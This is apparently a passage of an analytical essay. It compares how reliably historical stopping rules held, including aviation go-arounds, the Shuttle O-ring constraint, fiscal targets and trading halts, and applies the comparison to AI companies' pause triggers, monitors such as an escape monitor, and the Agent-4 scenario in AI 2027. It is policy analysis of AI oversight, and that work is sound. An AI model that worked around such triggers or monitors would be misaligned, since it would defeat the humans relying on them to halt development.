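| Rule | Who judged whether the trigger was met | Did the halt need a decision? | Length of halt | Who could waive or change the rule | Could rivals gain? | Record |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unstable approaches | The crew | Yes | Minutes | The captain, in the moment | Hardly | Held about 3% of the time |
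| O-ring constraint | The booster project's manager | Yes | Until repaired or explained away | The same manager | Little | Waived for all seven flights |
| Shuttle crosswind limit | Instruments | Yes, a routine one | A day | Launch managers | Little | Held on January 27, 1986 |
| US deficit targets | The president's budget office, from 1987 | No | A fiscal year | Congress | No | About a third of the cuts survived |
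| EU fiscal rules | The Commission and finance ministers | Yes | Years | The governments bound by them | Little | Kept a little over half the time |
| US trading halts | A computer, from share prices | No | 15 minutes in 2020 | Regulators and exchanges | No, since all trading stops | Held all four times in 2020 |
| China's trading halts | A computer, from share prices | No | 15 minutes or a day | The regulator | No, since all trading stops | Held on two days, then suspended |
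| US bank capital rules | Supervisors, from the bank's accounts | Yes, but the law limits the choice | Often permanent | Congress, with limited extensions by supervisors | Yes | Mixed, often too late |

Of these features, an automatic halt seems to help most. The halts that needed no new decision all began when the condition was met, while those that depended on the judgment of someone with a stake in the outcome often did not. But automatic halts do not last if somebody with the power to repeal them finds them too painful. Congress reversed most of its cuts within months, and China's regulator repealed its halt within a few hours.

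A halt is more likely to run its course if it begins automatically and ends before anyone can change the rule. A 15-minute trading halt ends before anyone could organize a campaign to repeal it, while an O-ring redesign or a year of spending cuts leaves plenty of time for one. A short halt is also less disruptive, but this matters less, because pilots' behavior shows that low disruption is not enough to make people follow a stopping rule.

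Outside measurement also helps, but less than it might seem. The people who measured share prices and crosswinds had no stake in the result and little room for interpretation. The European finance ministers were outsiders to the French and German budgets, but were lenient because the same rules bound them. Bank supervisors were more independent, but relied on the banks' own figures.

Stopping rules have failed even without rivalry. Pilots don't lose passengers to another airline by going around once, and no other space agency was about to overtake the Shuttle in 1986. People also break these rules when their own lives are at risk, as pilots do when they continue a landing they are required to abandon. A scenario writer therefore can't assume that the committee in *AI 2027* would stop Agent-4 just because its members might die too.

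### How AI pause triggers compare

Most of the AI pause triggers in companies' policies share the features of the rules that failed. The company that would have to stop controls most of the steps, the halt has no fixed end, and rivals could gain from it. NASA's constraint is the closest match because it also allowed work to continue if the people in charge could argue well enough that the next step was safe, and much the same people judged the argument.

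A few of the newer AI rules look more like trading halts. Anthropic's escape monitor acts without anyone making a new decision, and OpenAI's 30-minute rule for security alerts leaves people only a narrow choice. Anthropic's wait before using a new model for research ends after 14 days, which is less time than the company took to publish even its quickest recent revision of its safety policy. These rules are more likely to hold than a promise to stop until a problem is solved, but they also do less.

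Congress found it easier to keep rules about its own spending than to meet deficit targets. A developer can likewise control how much computing power it uses more directly than what its next model will be able to do. This is a reason to prefer a cap on computing power, as Lifland does, over a trigger based on capability. But the census example shows that people can also get around rules about their own actions if they are allowed to define the exceptions.

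### Famous failures and rare crises

Well-known cases like these overrepresent stopping rules that failed. People study the O-ring constraint because seven astronauts died, but hardly anyone writes about the launches NASA called off because of wind. The aviation figures are much less biased in this way, because they come from routine flights and include the vast majority that landed safely.

The differences between airlines may be more useful to a forecaster than the average. Suppose 4 percent of airlines go around on every unstable approach and the rest go around on 3 percent of them. The 4 percent is invented, but it fits the report of a couple of exceptions. If a randomly chosen airline goes around on the first unstable approach observed, the chance that it is one of the reliable airlines rises from 4 to 58 percent. A forecaster can therefore learn a lot about an organization from a single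 halt, provided the pressure to continue was as strong as it will be next time. The AI pauses of 2026 mostly don't meet that condition, because none of them required a company to give up its lead.

AI crises are rare, which makes these comparisons harder to use and could make companies either more or less likely to heed a trigger. Pilots and Shuttle managers became relaxed after many uneventful breaches. A company in its first real crisis won't have ignored the same alarm a hundred times, so it might take the alarm more seriously. But AI developers have already declared several thresholds met and released the models without a catastrophe. If this continues, staff could come to regard crossing a threshold as routine, much as NASA did with burned O-rings.

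Rare events also leave little chance to practice. The Civil Aviation Authority wants airlines to train crews to abandon landings from awkward positions close to the ground, because the usual exercise starts from a planned point with everyone prepared, unlike the situations where the decision is hardest. An AI company could similarly hold an unannounced rehearsal of stopping its most valuable training run. In 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic got some practice at stopping part of their work for a few weeks, but neither has had to practice stopping all of it while a competitor carries on.
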